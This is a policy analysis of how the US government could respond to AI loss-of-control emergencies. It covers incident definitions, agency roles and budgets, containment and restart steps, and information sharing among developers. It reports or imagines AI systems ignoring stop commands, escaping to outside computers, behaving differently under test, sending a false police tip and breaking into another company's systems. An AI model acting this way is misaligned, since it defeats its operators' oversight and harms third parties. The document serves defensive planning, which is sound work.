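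The most useful addition is the definition of a "control incident" in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. The definition covers incidents in a company's own tests, which the Kill Switch Act leaves out, and does not require that anyone outside the company be affected.

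However, an action counts as instructed if an attacker prompted it. A user who tricks a model into designing a pathogen therefore does not cause a control incident, nor does a thief who runs a stolen copy. The definition fits only one of the three scenarios that Wasil and colleagues described, the loss of control.

Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A company with an incident would then have three agencies to contact, and guidance written for companies cannot determine which of them leads the response. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, its main public results were good guidance for companies and a road map for more guidance, neither of which is a response plan with a named federal leader.

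### An emergency role for the testing institute

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into CAISI+, which would stay in the Department of Commerce but have direct access to the White House. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council.

Suppose CAISI+ found that an unreleased model could probably break out of its developer's servers. The director could call the National Security Advisor immediately, submit an assessment for the President's daily intelligence briefing, and issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" through the channels used for terrorism warnings. The director could also convene an emergency session of the council's senior committees. A tester's finding could reach the President within hours, without passing through officials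 who might not understand it.

The power to convene those committees is the doubtful part. Cabinet members and their deputies sit on them, and the President's security staff normally run them, so they might well resent being summoned by an office inside the Commerce Department. A guaranteed seat at any meeting on an AI emergency would be easier to get and almost as useful.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government, while other departments keep their own specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a basis in law. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew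 the amendment.

| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | $59.2 million |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | About $100 million |
| UK AISI, fiscal 2026, for comparison | $88 million |

CAISI+ costs more partly because it would need its own secure computers. Some tests require a complete copy of a model's weights, which a foreign intelligence service would be eager to steal. The Federation of American Scientists wants a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand a hostile state. 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

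The proposal's target was full capacity in early 2027, and it allows at least 18 months to get there. If Congress instead provided the money in January 2027, full capacity would come in July 2028 at the earliest. The plan also calls for an emergency-response directorate, but its staffing breakdown lists only research, security operations, policy and support. Congress should ask how many people would be on duty at night.

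Wasil and colleagues want at least one hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. A week has 168 hours, and one employee covers about 35 of them after holidays and training, so filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, and filling two takes ten. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a two-seat desk costs $3 million a year, which is a small part of the CAISI+ budget but almost a third of CAISI's present appropriation.

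CAISI's dependence on companies' goodwill is a more difficult problem. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* reports that one developer received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability and regulation. Companies would have more reason to hold back if the people testing their models could also shut them down. This favours having CAISI advise and someone else order any shutdown. But CAISI's advice could still lead to a shutdown, so Congress should require companies to give it access to test their most capable models before relying on it in an emergency.

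### A new body: from a proposed unit to the Super Intelligence Force

Wasil and colleagues recommended a dedicated emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers when something went wrong. Without waiting for reports, officials would regularly interview employees at frontier developers, and resident inspectors would work inside the companies with privileged access to security information. The government would write plans for particular scenarios and specify which department was responsible for what.

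In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees are alarmed by the new model but don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. The interviews address this problem, which no command structure can fix, because an official who had met those employees every few months would be an obvious person to call.

Wasil and colleagues cited the White House's pandemic preparedness office as a model, but its staff then dwindled to almost nothing in 2025, even though Congress had created the office by law. A new emergency body tends to lose staff when its emergency has not happened for a while, whereas a fire service or cyber agency has other work that keeps its people in practice.

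President Trump announced a new body of a different kind on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, each of whom keeps another job. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* gives the division of work:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads a committee on reporting and response.
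- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton also runs a working group with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on carrying out the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed in September.

The Force's mandate is mostly to study and recommend. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Clayton has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, including how companies report breaches under existing law. The Force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Michael is to develop "early warnings and systemized notifications" from developers, according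 to the White House account carried by NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The account also says the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has nevertheless told companies they must disclose incidents immediately, and that its leaders warned that delay "will not be tolerated". Clayton has said that enforcement would come through the FTC or the Justice Department. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then did not, but a company that made no such promise would be harder to act against.

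Ferguson's presence may also make companies less candid, because a full report exposes them to legal risk. If Michael's committee shares reports with Ferguson's, a company's lawyers will want to review every sentence before the company sends its report. The Force could reduce this delay by agreeing that enforcement staff will not see a first report until the emergency is over.

The Force would be useful in an emergency because its leaders could quickly reach the President and a company's chief executive. Clayton can also call on the intelligence agencies, which matters most if a foreign state has stolen a model. But leading a response would take more than these connections. The Force's known arrangements concern policy, and all four leaders have full-time jobs elsewhere. They don't include the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Homeland Security, although bills before Congress would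 give one or the other the power to suspend a model. Those secretaries' departments also house CAISI and CISA, respectively.

The group may also be short-lived. CNA reports that the White House formally established it for 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the first meeting on 15 October. Unless the President extends the group's term, Michael's reporting system will need another owner by then, and companies will need to know who it is.

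### Who holds the expertise?

Developers know far more about their own models than anyone else does. Among governments, Britain has the best-resourced testing institute, the EU has the strongest legal right to inspect, and the United States is closest to most of the companies.

| | Staff and money | Access to models | Security clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million appropriation; less than a third of UK AISI's staff | Voluntary agreements | Relies partly on cleared specialists in other agencies |
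| UK AISI | $88 million in fiscal 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Vets staff, with higher levels for some posts |
| EU AI Office | More than 100 experts; about $54 million to begin operations | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Member states vet their own nationals |
| Developers | The people who built the model | Weights, code and logs | Some cleared staff, mainly for government work |

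Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. The figures probably differ because Transformer includes $5 million a year from a temporary loan in CAISI's budget.

Money explains only part of the difference. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models that summer listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI is also better connected within government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which already handles cyber emergencies.

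CAISI has had an unsettled year. The White House removed one director four days after he started, his successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs both NIST and CAISI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work for Cairncross and the President's science adviser. A White House official said the move was needed because of trouble coordinating with Commerce. It would help in an emergency by putting someone who understands the test results close to the people making decisions. But critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the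 industry. Losing three senior people would also hurt an office as small as CAISI. It would be better to post one official to the White House and leave the testing, and the right to put a finding in writing, with CAISI.

The EU AI Office's legal powers would help it most before a crisis, when it has time to request documents and run tests. It has no intelligence service of its own, and national governments decide which secrets to share. If a member state learned from a spy that someone planned to steal a model, the Office might be among the last to hear.

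Even developers do not see everything their models do. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that the company did not detect it until late September. A government should therefore expect a developer to know how its model works, but not assume that the developer knows what the model has done.

Security clearances cause delays for both the government and developers. An official may hold intelligence that a developer's engineers aren't allowed to read but may need in order to know where to look. American rules let the head of an agency disclose classified information to an uncleared person in an emergency if it is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the country. That exception is useful for showing one document to one engineer, but a response lasting several weeks needs people who already have clearance, which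 can take months to get.

### Borrowing experts

People who can test frontier models can usually earn more by training them, and governments cannot simply outbid the developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* found that the best-paid post in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was advertising an evaluation job at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

Secondment avoids part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress he wants specialists to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Someone who left a developer last year knows its systems and whom to call there, but may also hold its shares or hope to return. Appointments can also fail for political reasons. The White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the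 reason. A fixed term with published rules on shareholdings would guard against bias and protect the official from accusations of it.

Standing contracts work better for tasks that a government can describe in advance, such as examining logs or checking whether a copy of a model is still running. The United States has 44 federally funded research centres, which are run by outside organisations and may handle sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot. MITRE runs one that already does cybersecurity work for the Department of Commerce. A contract could require the contractor to supply four analysts within six hours at any time of year. It should also fix the price, because it is hard to negotiate well during an emergency.

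Embedded evaluators would know the most when an emergency began, because they would have spent months inside the company. The US nuclear regulator already uses a version of this idea, keeping at least two resident inspectors at each site. It normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's managers. Amodei and Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, have promoted outside evaluators for AI, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Inspectors whom the government appoints and pays would not have that problem, but they would need a law or a firm contract to get access.

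A reserve of cleared experts would cost less than permanent staff. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, train for a few days a year and report when called, like many of the people FEMA sends to disasters. The US Army did something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. That example also shows the potential for conflicts of interest, because much of the best AI talent works for companies that might cause the emergency or profit from it.

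A reserve has to be larger if some of its members have a conflict of interest. Suppose a response needs 12 experts, a third of the reserve works for the company whose model has failed, and only half of the others are free that week. The reserve then needs 36 members, because 12 would have to stand aside and only 12 of the remaining 24 could come. If employees of rival companies also had to stand aside, the reserve might need twice as many members, or a larger share of academics and retired engineers.

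### When a company advises on its own failure

The oil company BP's behaviour during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill is a good reason for officials to be careful when they depend on a company in an emergency. BP operated the well and had the equipment on the seabed, so officials had to work with it to stop the leak. Early public estimates put the flow at about 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later concluded that it had started at around 62,000. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by withholding evidence that the flow was much higher than it had said. The underestimate mattered to the response because engineers need to know how fast a well is flowing before they design a cap for it.

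A developer would face the same temptation with a model that earns it $100 million a day. It might sincerely believe that the trouble was minor, that its patch had worked, and that customers could safely return. But excluding the developer from the response would be worse, because outsiders might need days to learn what its engineers could explain in ten minutes.

Officials can keep the developer involved in the response if they take its financial interests into account when judging its advice. They can act immediately on a warning that the danger is greater than they think, since giving that warning could hurt the developer's revenue. But if the developer says the danger is smaller than they think, or over, someone it does not pay should check before officials scale back the response. The check could be as simple as an evaluator watching the developer send the shutdown command and then reading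 the logs.

Experts from a rival company have a conflict of interest, since their employer would gain customers from a long shutdown. They can help with technical work, such as finding the flaw that let an agent escape, but they should not advise on how long the model stays offline. The official in charge makes that decision and should record which advisers had a financial interest in it.

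## Containing the system: steps after the order

After an official orders a company to stop a model, or the company decides to stop it on its own, engineers still have to carry out the decision. The developer can usually switch off the copies it runs itself. But as of December 2026, nobody in the United States has both the legal authority and the technical means to search for copies elsewhere, and no official has a general power to decide when the model may return to service.

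In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent repairs software in the company's own data centre. One night the agent ignores a command to stop and connects to outside computers it has no reason to contact. The developer also sells the underlying model through two cloud hosts, companies that rent out computing power. A hospital group uses the model to sort urgent cases, and a security firm uses it to spot intruders on its clients' networks. The table shows who could act if all these companies were American.

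| Step | Who has the technical means | Who has the authority | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Developer; outside testers if it admits them | Developer | A general right for officials to see the logs |
| Preserve evidence | Developer, cloud hosts and customers, each for its own records | The same; courts, on request | One instruction that reaches them all |
| Limit access | Developer and cloud hosts; customers, on their own systems | The same | Little, for known copies |
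| Stop the system | Developer and cloud hosts | The same | A dedicated federal power to compel them |
| Look for copies | Cloud hosts and network operators, each on its own equipment | Police, with a warrant for a particular place | Anyone able to organise a search across companies |
| Restore services | Developer, cloud hosts and customers | The same | A list of who depends on the model |
| Decide when to resume | Developer | Developer | An outsider entitled to refuse |

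### RAND's advice and the 2026 framework

In their RAND report, Somani and colleagues assign much of the containment work to developers, who should prepare rapid and flexible measures, set out how staff pass warnings up the company, and rehearse. Governments would help protect model weights, improve the tracking of computing resources, and protect employees who report a danger. Somani and colleagues also treat containment as partly an unsolved scientific problem. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, so developers need to research other methods.

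Gruetzemacher starts from what a system needs in order to run, chiefly data centres, networks and electricity. Responders can stop it by taking these away, however clever it is. He sorts the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 disrupts one facility at most. Responders watch the system more closely, isolate it or switch it off.
- Class 1 restricts shared infrastructure, such as networks or a cloud host's data centres across a region.
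- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, over a wide area. This could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he reserves it for an imminent threat of human disempowerment.

Both works warn that containment becomes much harder once a system controls outside resources. They differ on what governments and companies most need to develop. Somani and colleagues want advances in technical AI safety, while Gruetzemacher thinks governments can make progress now with physical switches and backup supplies. He is right about a system confined to one building, because no model runs without power. But if copies may exist elsewhere, somebody has to recognise them, which requires better science.

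The evidence behind both papers is thin because there was little experience of containment to draw on. Both cite research in which models showed deception or other behaviour that undermines human control. Somani and colleagues also looked at companies' published safety frameworks and found no consistent approach to escalation. Gruetzemacher borrows his measures from other fields and says they need significant additional work before governments could use them. His Class 0 is the most useful class for most planners, although it doesn't fit neatly with his definition of loss of control because it includes events that a developer can easily stop.

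### Verify the report and preserve the evidence

In the example, the engineers can check the essential fact in minutes by sending the stop command again by a separate route and watching whether the agent's programs end. Finding out why it ignored the first command will take longer, and the next steps should not wait for that. Records of what the agent did are better evidence than further laboratory tests, which may mislead the engineers. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests.

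Officials also need to judge how serious the incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in live use, and level 4 covers widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The scale is useful for tracking trends across many deployments, but it could underrate the agent in the example, which might count as an isolated incident at level 2 even though an agent that its developer cannot stop deserves an immediate response.

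Engineers should preserve evidence before they change anything, if they can do so safely. A computer's working memory is lost when the power goes off, and it may hold the only record of the agent's latest instructions. If the agent is already off the network, engineers should take a few minutes to copy that memory. If it is still connected, they should cut the power immediately, even though the memory will be lost. They also need to copy the logs to a machine the agent cannot reach, in case it has altered them.

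The developer holds only part of the record. The cloud hosts know which outside computers their machines contacted, and the hospital group knows what the model did with its files. Investigators can send each of them a legal demand but first have to identify them, so the developer's customer list is among the first things officials should ask for.

It would be a mistake for a developer to delete the model in a hurry to look safe, because investigators may need it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause. Its investigators would have extensive "black-box" access, which means putting questions to the model and studying the answers, and some "white-box" access to its inner workings. Both require a working copy, which the developer can keep on a machine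 with no network connection.

### Limit access before stopping everything

Graduated measures let responders act on weak evidence, because the mild ones cause little disruption and are easy to undo. A developer can block particular accounts, cap the number of requests per hour, switch off a capability such as running code, forbid certain uses, or stop the model altogether. Blocking accounts works best against people who misuse a model. When the agent itself is the problem, the developer should first remove its network connection, its passwords and its permission to start other programs.

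Customers can act without waiting for the developer. The hospital group, for example, can cancel the passwords it issued to let the model read its records. A cloud host can disconnect the machines it rents out. A network operator may be unable to tell the agent's encrypted traffic from other traffic, so it might have to cut off the whole data centre, disconnecting every company in it. Officials can't do any of this themselves. They have to ask these organisations to act or, where the law allows, order them to.

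The harder question is how strong the evidence should be before responders move to a harsher measure. Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage that the class itself would cause. But he applies this threshold to the damage that society has suffered, which would mean waiting for the harm. It is better to compare a measure's cost with the harm it would probably prevent. A measure is then worth taking if

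p × H × r > C

where p is the probability that the system is really out of control, H is the harm if nobody acts, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost.

Suppose H is $5 billion, counting every kind of harm in dollars for simplicity. Removing the agent's connections and passwords costs $10 million and prevents 60% of the harm, so it is worth doing if p is above about 0.3%. Stopping every copy of the model costs $150 million and prevents 90%. The extra $140 million prevents only another 30% of the harm, so it is worth spending if p is above about 9%. Responders could reasonably disconnect the agent on a suspicion and stop the whole model only when they had better evidence.

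Delay makes the milder measure less useful. Gruetzemacher expects few cases between a system confined to one data centre and one that has spread widely, because a system able to leave one site is unlikely to stop at two or three. An hour spent debating whether to disconnect the agent could therefore do much more harm than disconnecting it by mistake.

### What a shutdown breaks

Stopping every copy of the model would also stop the hospital group's triage. The security firm would be unable to monitor its clients' networks, perhaps while the agent was attacking them. Gruetzemacher lists defensive AI among the mildest measures, but defenders could not use it if their tools ran on the model responders had switched off. A telephone company that used the model to route calls around faults might struggle to keep lines open for the emergency response.

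Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to "fail safe", so that a system disconnects if the breaker itself is compromised. That makes sense for the agent. For the hospital, disconnection is safe only if something else can take over, such as an earlier version of the model. A fallback of this kind requires several things in advance:

- The developer has to keep the earlier weights, the software that runs them and enough spare computing power. If the spare machines can carry only a tenth of normal traffic, it also has to know which customers come first.
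- The customer has to test the earlier model on its own work. Instructions written for the newer model may give worse answers on the older one, or answers in a form that the hospital's software can't read.
- Somebody has to check that the earlier model does not have the same fault. Versions of a model often share training data and safeguards.
- The hospital's staff have to be able to work without any model until the changeover is complete.

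Deciding which customers come first is difficult. If a hospital group bought its triage software from a small company that rents the model from a cloud host, the developer may not know that patients depend on the model. Health regulators could address this by requiring hospitals to record which models they rely on and tell the suppliers.

A working fallback also lets officials act on weaker evidence. If stopping the model would cost $1 billion without a fallback, rather than $150 million with one, the extra cost over the milder measure rises to $990 million, and the probability needed to justify a full stop rises from about 9% to 66%. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about power and food supplies: leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they expect people to survive it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging incidents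 may become persistent as agents spread through economic and technical systems. Hospitals could therefore need their fallbacks more than once.

### Looking for copies

The developer can compare the programs running on its own machines with a list of those that should be, and check its records for large data transfers. It has no right to search anyone else's machines. Each cloud host can search its own equipment as far as its contracts and its customers' encryption allow, but it has no general duty to do so when another company loses control of a model. Police can obtain a warrant for a particular place, but they first need to know which place to search.

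The federal government cannot fill this gap from its own records. The Future Society points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Somani and colleagues recommend tracking computing resources, which would at least show officials which companies to ask. Congress could then require large cloud hosts to keep someone on duty and to search for a model matching a given description within hours of a request. The host would report whether it had found a match, and investigators would need a warrant to see a customer's data.

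Responders may also need to remove copies of the system that they find but do not control. RAND's Michael Vermeer has proposed building specialised AI to hunt a rogue system. Gruetzemacher thinks this would be more useful after containment than during it, because a hunter would not immediately cut off the rogue system's computing or power. He also warns that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so a government that released one could have a second system to contain.

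### When the weights are public or stolen

In the theft and release scenarios from Wasil and colleagues, an order to the developer would stop only the developer's own copies. Taking a published file off its website would slow new downloads but leave existing copies intact. Anyone with a copy could alter it and remove the safeguards. After a theft, there may be only one other copy at first, so a fast search is worthwhile.

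The need for computing power gives governments some leverage. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Running it would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing for working memory. That rules out an ordinary laptop, but a medium-sized company could rent the chips. Cloud hosts could refuse to run a known dangerous model, recognising unaltered copies by their digital fingerprint. A thief could evade this check by changing the file, which would change the fingerprint.

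Measures like these mostly gain time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that raising the cost of a dangerous capability deters those who were only just willing to pay for it. A determined state would probably pay more. Controls can also weaken without any change of policy, for instance as chips become cheaper. In the long run, Sytsma argues, governments have to control what turns a model's capability into harm. For a model that helps design pathogens, that would mean checks on orders for biological material, along with vaccines and hospital beds. For a model that finds weaknesses in software, it would mean fixing them quickly.

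After a model is stolen, the developer's engineers could use their own copy to find the software weaknesses that a thief would find, and warn the software's owners so they can repair them. Restricting the developer's copy to vetted defenders would usually be better than ordering a complete shutdown, which would take this tool from defenders and leave the thief's copy running.

### Could a capable system evade containment?

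The main doubt about these steps is that a capable system might resist them by hiding copies of itself, misleading the engineers who examine it or persuading someone to help it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options a government could still try against a hostile system spread across the world: specialised AI, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics over a huge area. No government should rely on any of these because, according to Vox, each has mixed chances of success and would do heavy collateral damage.

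Most plausible cases are less extreme. In most loss-of-control scenarios that researchers have worked out in detail, people regain control, though often after great harm. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by capability and by how deeply they have spread into infrastructure. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable machines. A swarm of agents may be hard to eradicate, but each agent is simple. A weak system with little reach is a nuisance. Only a system that is both capable and widely entrenched would be likely to defeat every step described here.

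This reply has limits, because the classification does not show how likely each case is, and a newly escaped system could become an entrenched one. It still supports preparing for the ordinary cases, where a quick response can keep an incident from getting worse. Gruetzemacher also argues that engineers do not have to outwit a system if they rely on physical limits it cannot get around. For example, people could shut down a power supply by hand, and restarting it could require two people to be present. Such a shutdown would stop a system that needed that supply, but not copies running elsewhere.

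### Restoring services and deciding when to resume

The developer can restore services before it resumes using the model that failed. The hospital group might move to the earlier version within hours and stay on it for weeks. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting affected machines in a "safe mode", in which engineers can run checks before normal operation. If responders cannot be sure they have removed the threat, they can leave some restrictions in place or replace the equipment, although he doubts that governments would pay for replacement except in the worst case.

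The decision to resume needs a test that the developer cannot adjust to suit itself. Somani and colleagues recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in such a case. Together, these suggest keeping the model offline until the developer can again support the claim that failed. If the claim was that the agent could not ignore a stop command, the developer would have to show an independent evaluator that the command now works, not just promise closer monitoring.

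Testing alone can't show that the agent is safe to restart. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If the agent performed a million tasks a day, a fault rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. The developer should therefore restart the agent without its outside connections and restore them one at a time, with an official authorized to stop the process at each stage.

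## Bringing in other developers: channels and joint command

A developer that has contained its own model may still have information that its rivals need within hours. As of December 2026, the largest American developers have a private channel for such warnings, but no law requires them to use it, and no official has a general power to order them all to pause. Rivals could share command of a technical repair under a contract, but they would need help from Congress to decide jointly to withhold their products.

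### When a rival needs to know

One developer's emergency can become another's in several ways:

- **A shared weakness.** Developers train and confine their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures in September 2026. Rivals need to know the technique and any fix.
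- **Agents inside another company's systems**, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The victim needs to know whose agents they are and who can stop them.
- **Stolen weights.** The thief may try the same route into other developers, which need to know how the thief got in.
- **A dangerous capability that rivals are about to reach.** If tests show that a new model can design pathogens, a company a month behind needs the results before it releases its own.

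After a theft or a containment failure, each rival can respond to a warning by repairing its own systems, without coordinating with the others. A warning about a capability may achieve little unless several companies also agree to wait, and antitrust law treats that kind of agreement much more harshly than sharing a warning.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs the main channel between developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrow. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

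Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection and repairs to a company's own systems. The entry on incident response covers only advance planning. A member could still use a warning to search its own network during an emergency, but the brief does not provide for members to run a response together. Under the brief, the affected developer's own staff are expected to lead.

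The Frontier Model Forum has published no deadline for sharing information. If the Californian developer whose weights were stolen is a member, it could tell the other five members that same morning how the thief got in, or never tell them. Even a prompt warning would not reach SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, or any Chinese developer. The agreement also fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because its threat category covers attacks on frontier models, not attacks by them. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Three months later the Forum was still working on this and still exploring what to share with governments.

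Most of the evidence that the channel works comes from the Forum itself. The Forum says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved their security as a result, but it does not say how many warnings they sent or how quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the channel to help one another detect Chinese copying of their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that relays a Bloomberg report. All three stood to gain from that exchange, whereas a company that has to admit its own failure has much less reason to use the channel.

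### The government's channels

In January 2025 CISA published an AI playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the playbook as a guide for organisations that develop, provide or adopt AI. Companies can voluntarily send CISA details of an attack or a weakness and mark how widely CISA may share them, using a colour code that runs from named recipients only to the general public. CISA can then alert other companies, agencies and foreign partners.

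The playbook deals with cybersecurity, so it suits a theft of model weights much better than a model that helps design a pathogen. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, but Congress has recently kept it in force through short extensions. The think tank FDD (2026) recorded one that ran only to 30 January 2026. On 13 November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described the act as close to expiry again. A company's lawyers would have to spend part of the first hour of an emergency checking whether the act was still in force before they could approve a warning.

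The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Companies in several industries already exchange warnings through such centers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the creation of the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026 a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" but gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center appears not to have opened since.

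*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's center, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing bodies instead of a new center. The Forum's director told Congress in June that building on existing relationships would be faster (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both organizations have a stake in the question because a new center might displace the channels they run, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports their argument.

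The government has moved faster on software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, weeks after an executive order required it, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI discovers. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that engineers from government and industry work together to rank and fix them. If a stolen model began finding vulnerabilities in banking software, Gold Eagle could help distribute the fixes. It was not designed to handle flaws in an AI model's own safeguards or to track escaped agents.

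### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but warning a rival about an attack is seldom a problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 act added an express exemption for it. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

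An agreement to pause is legally far riskier. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a joint slowdown could fall into this group, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it lawful. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different to a court. In September 2026, soon after the heads of leading developers publicly endorsed a slowdown, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

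Anthropic proposed a limited antitrust waiver, but an OpenAI executive said the companies could work together on safety without one, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller firms share his concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

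Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One suggested that the Justice Department promptly issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Such guidance should be enough for warnings, but it would not make a joint pause legally safe, because private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue.

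Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. FEMA used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, months after the pandemic began. The section concerns preparedness and production, so it would suit joint emergency planning better than a pause. The government would also need to approve the agreement before an emergency began.

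### Liability, trade secrets and competitive advantage

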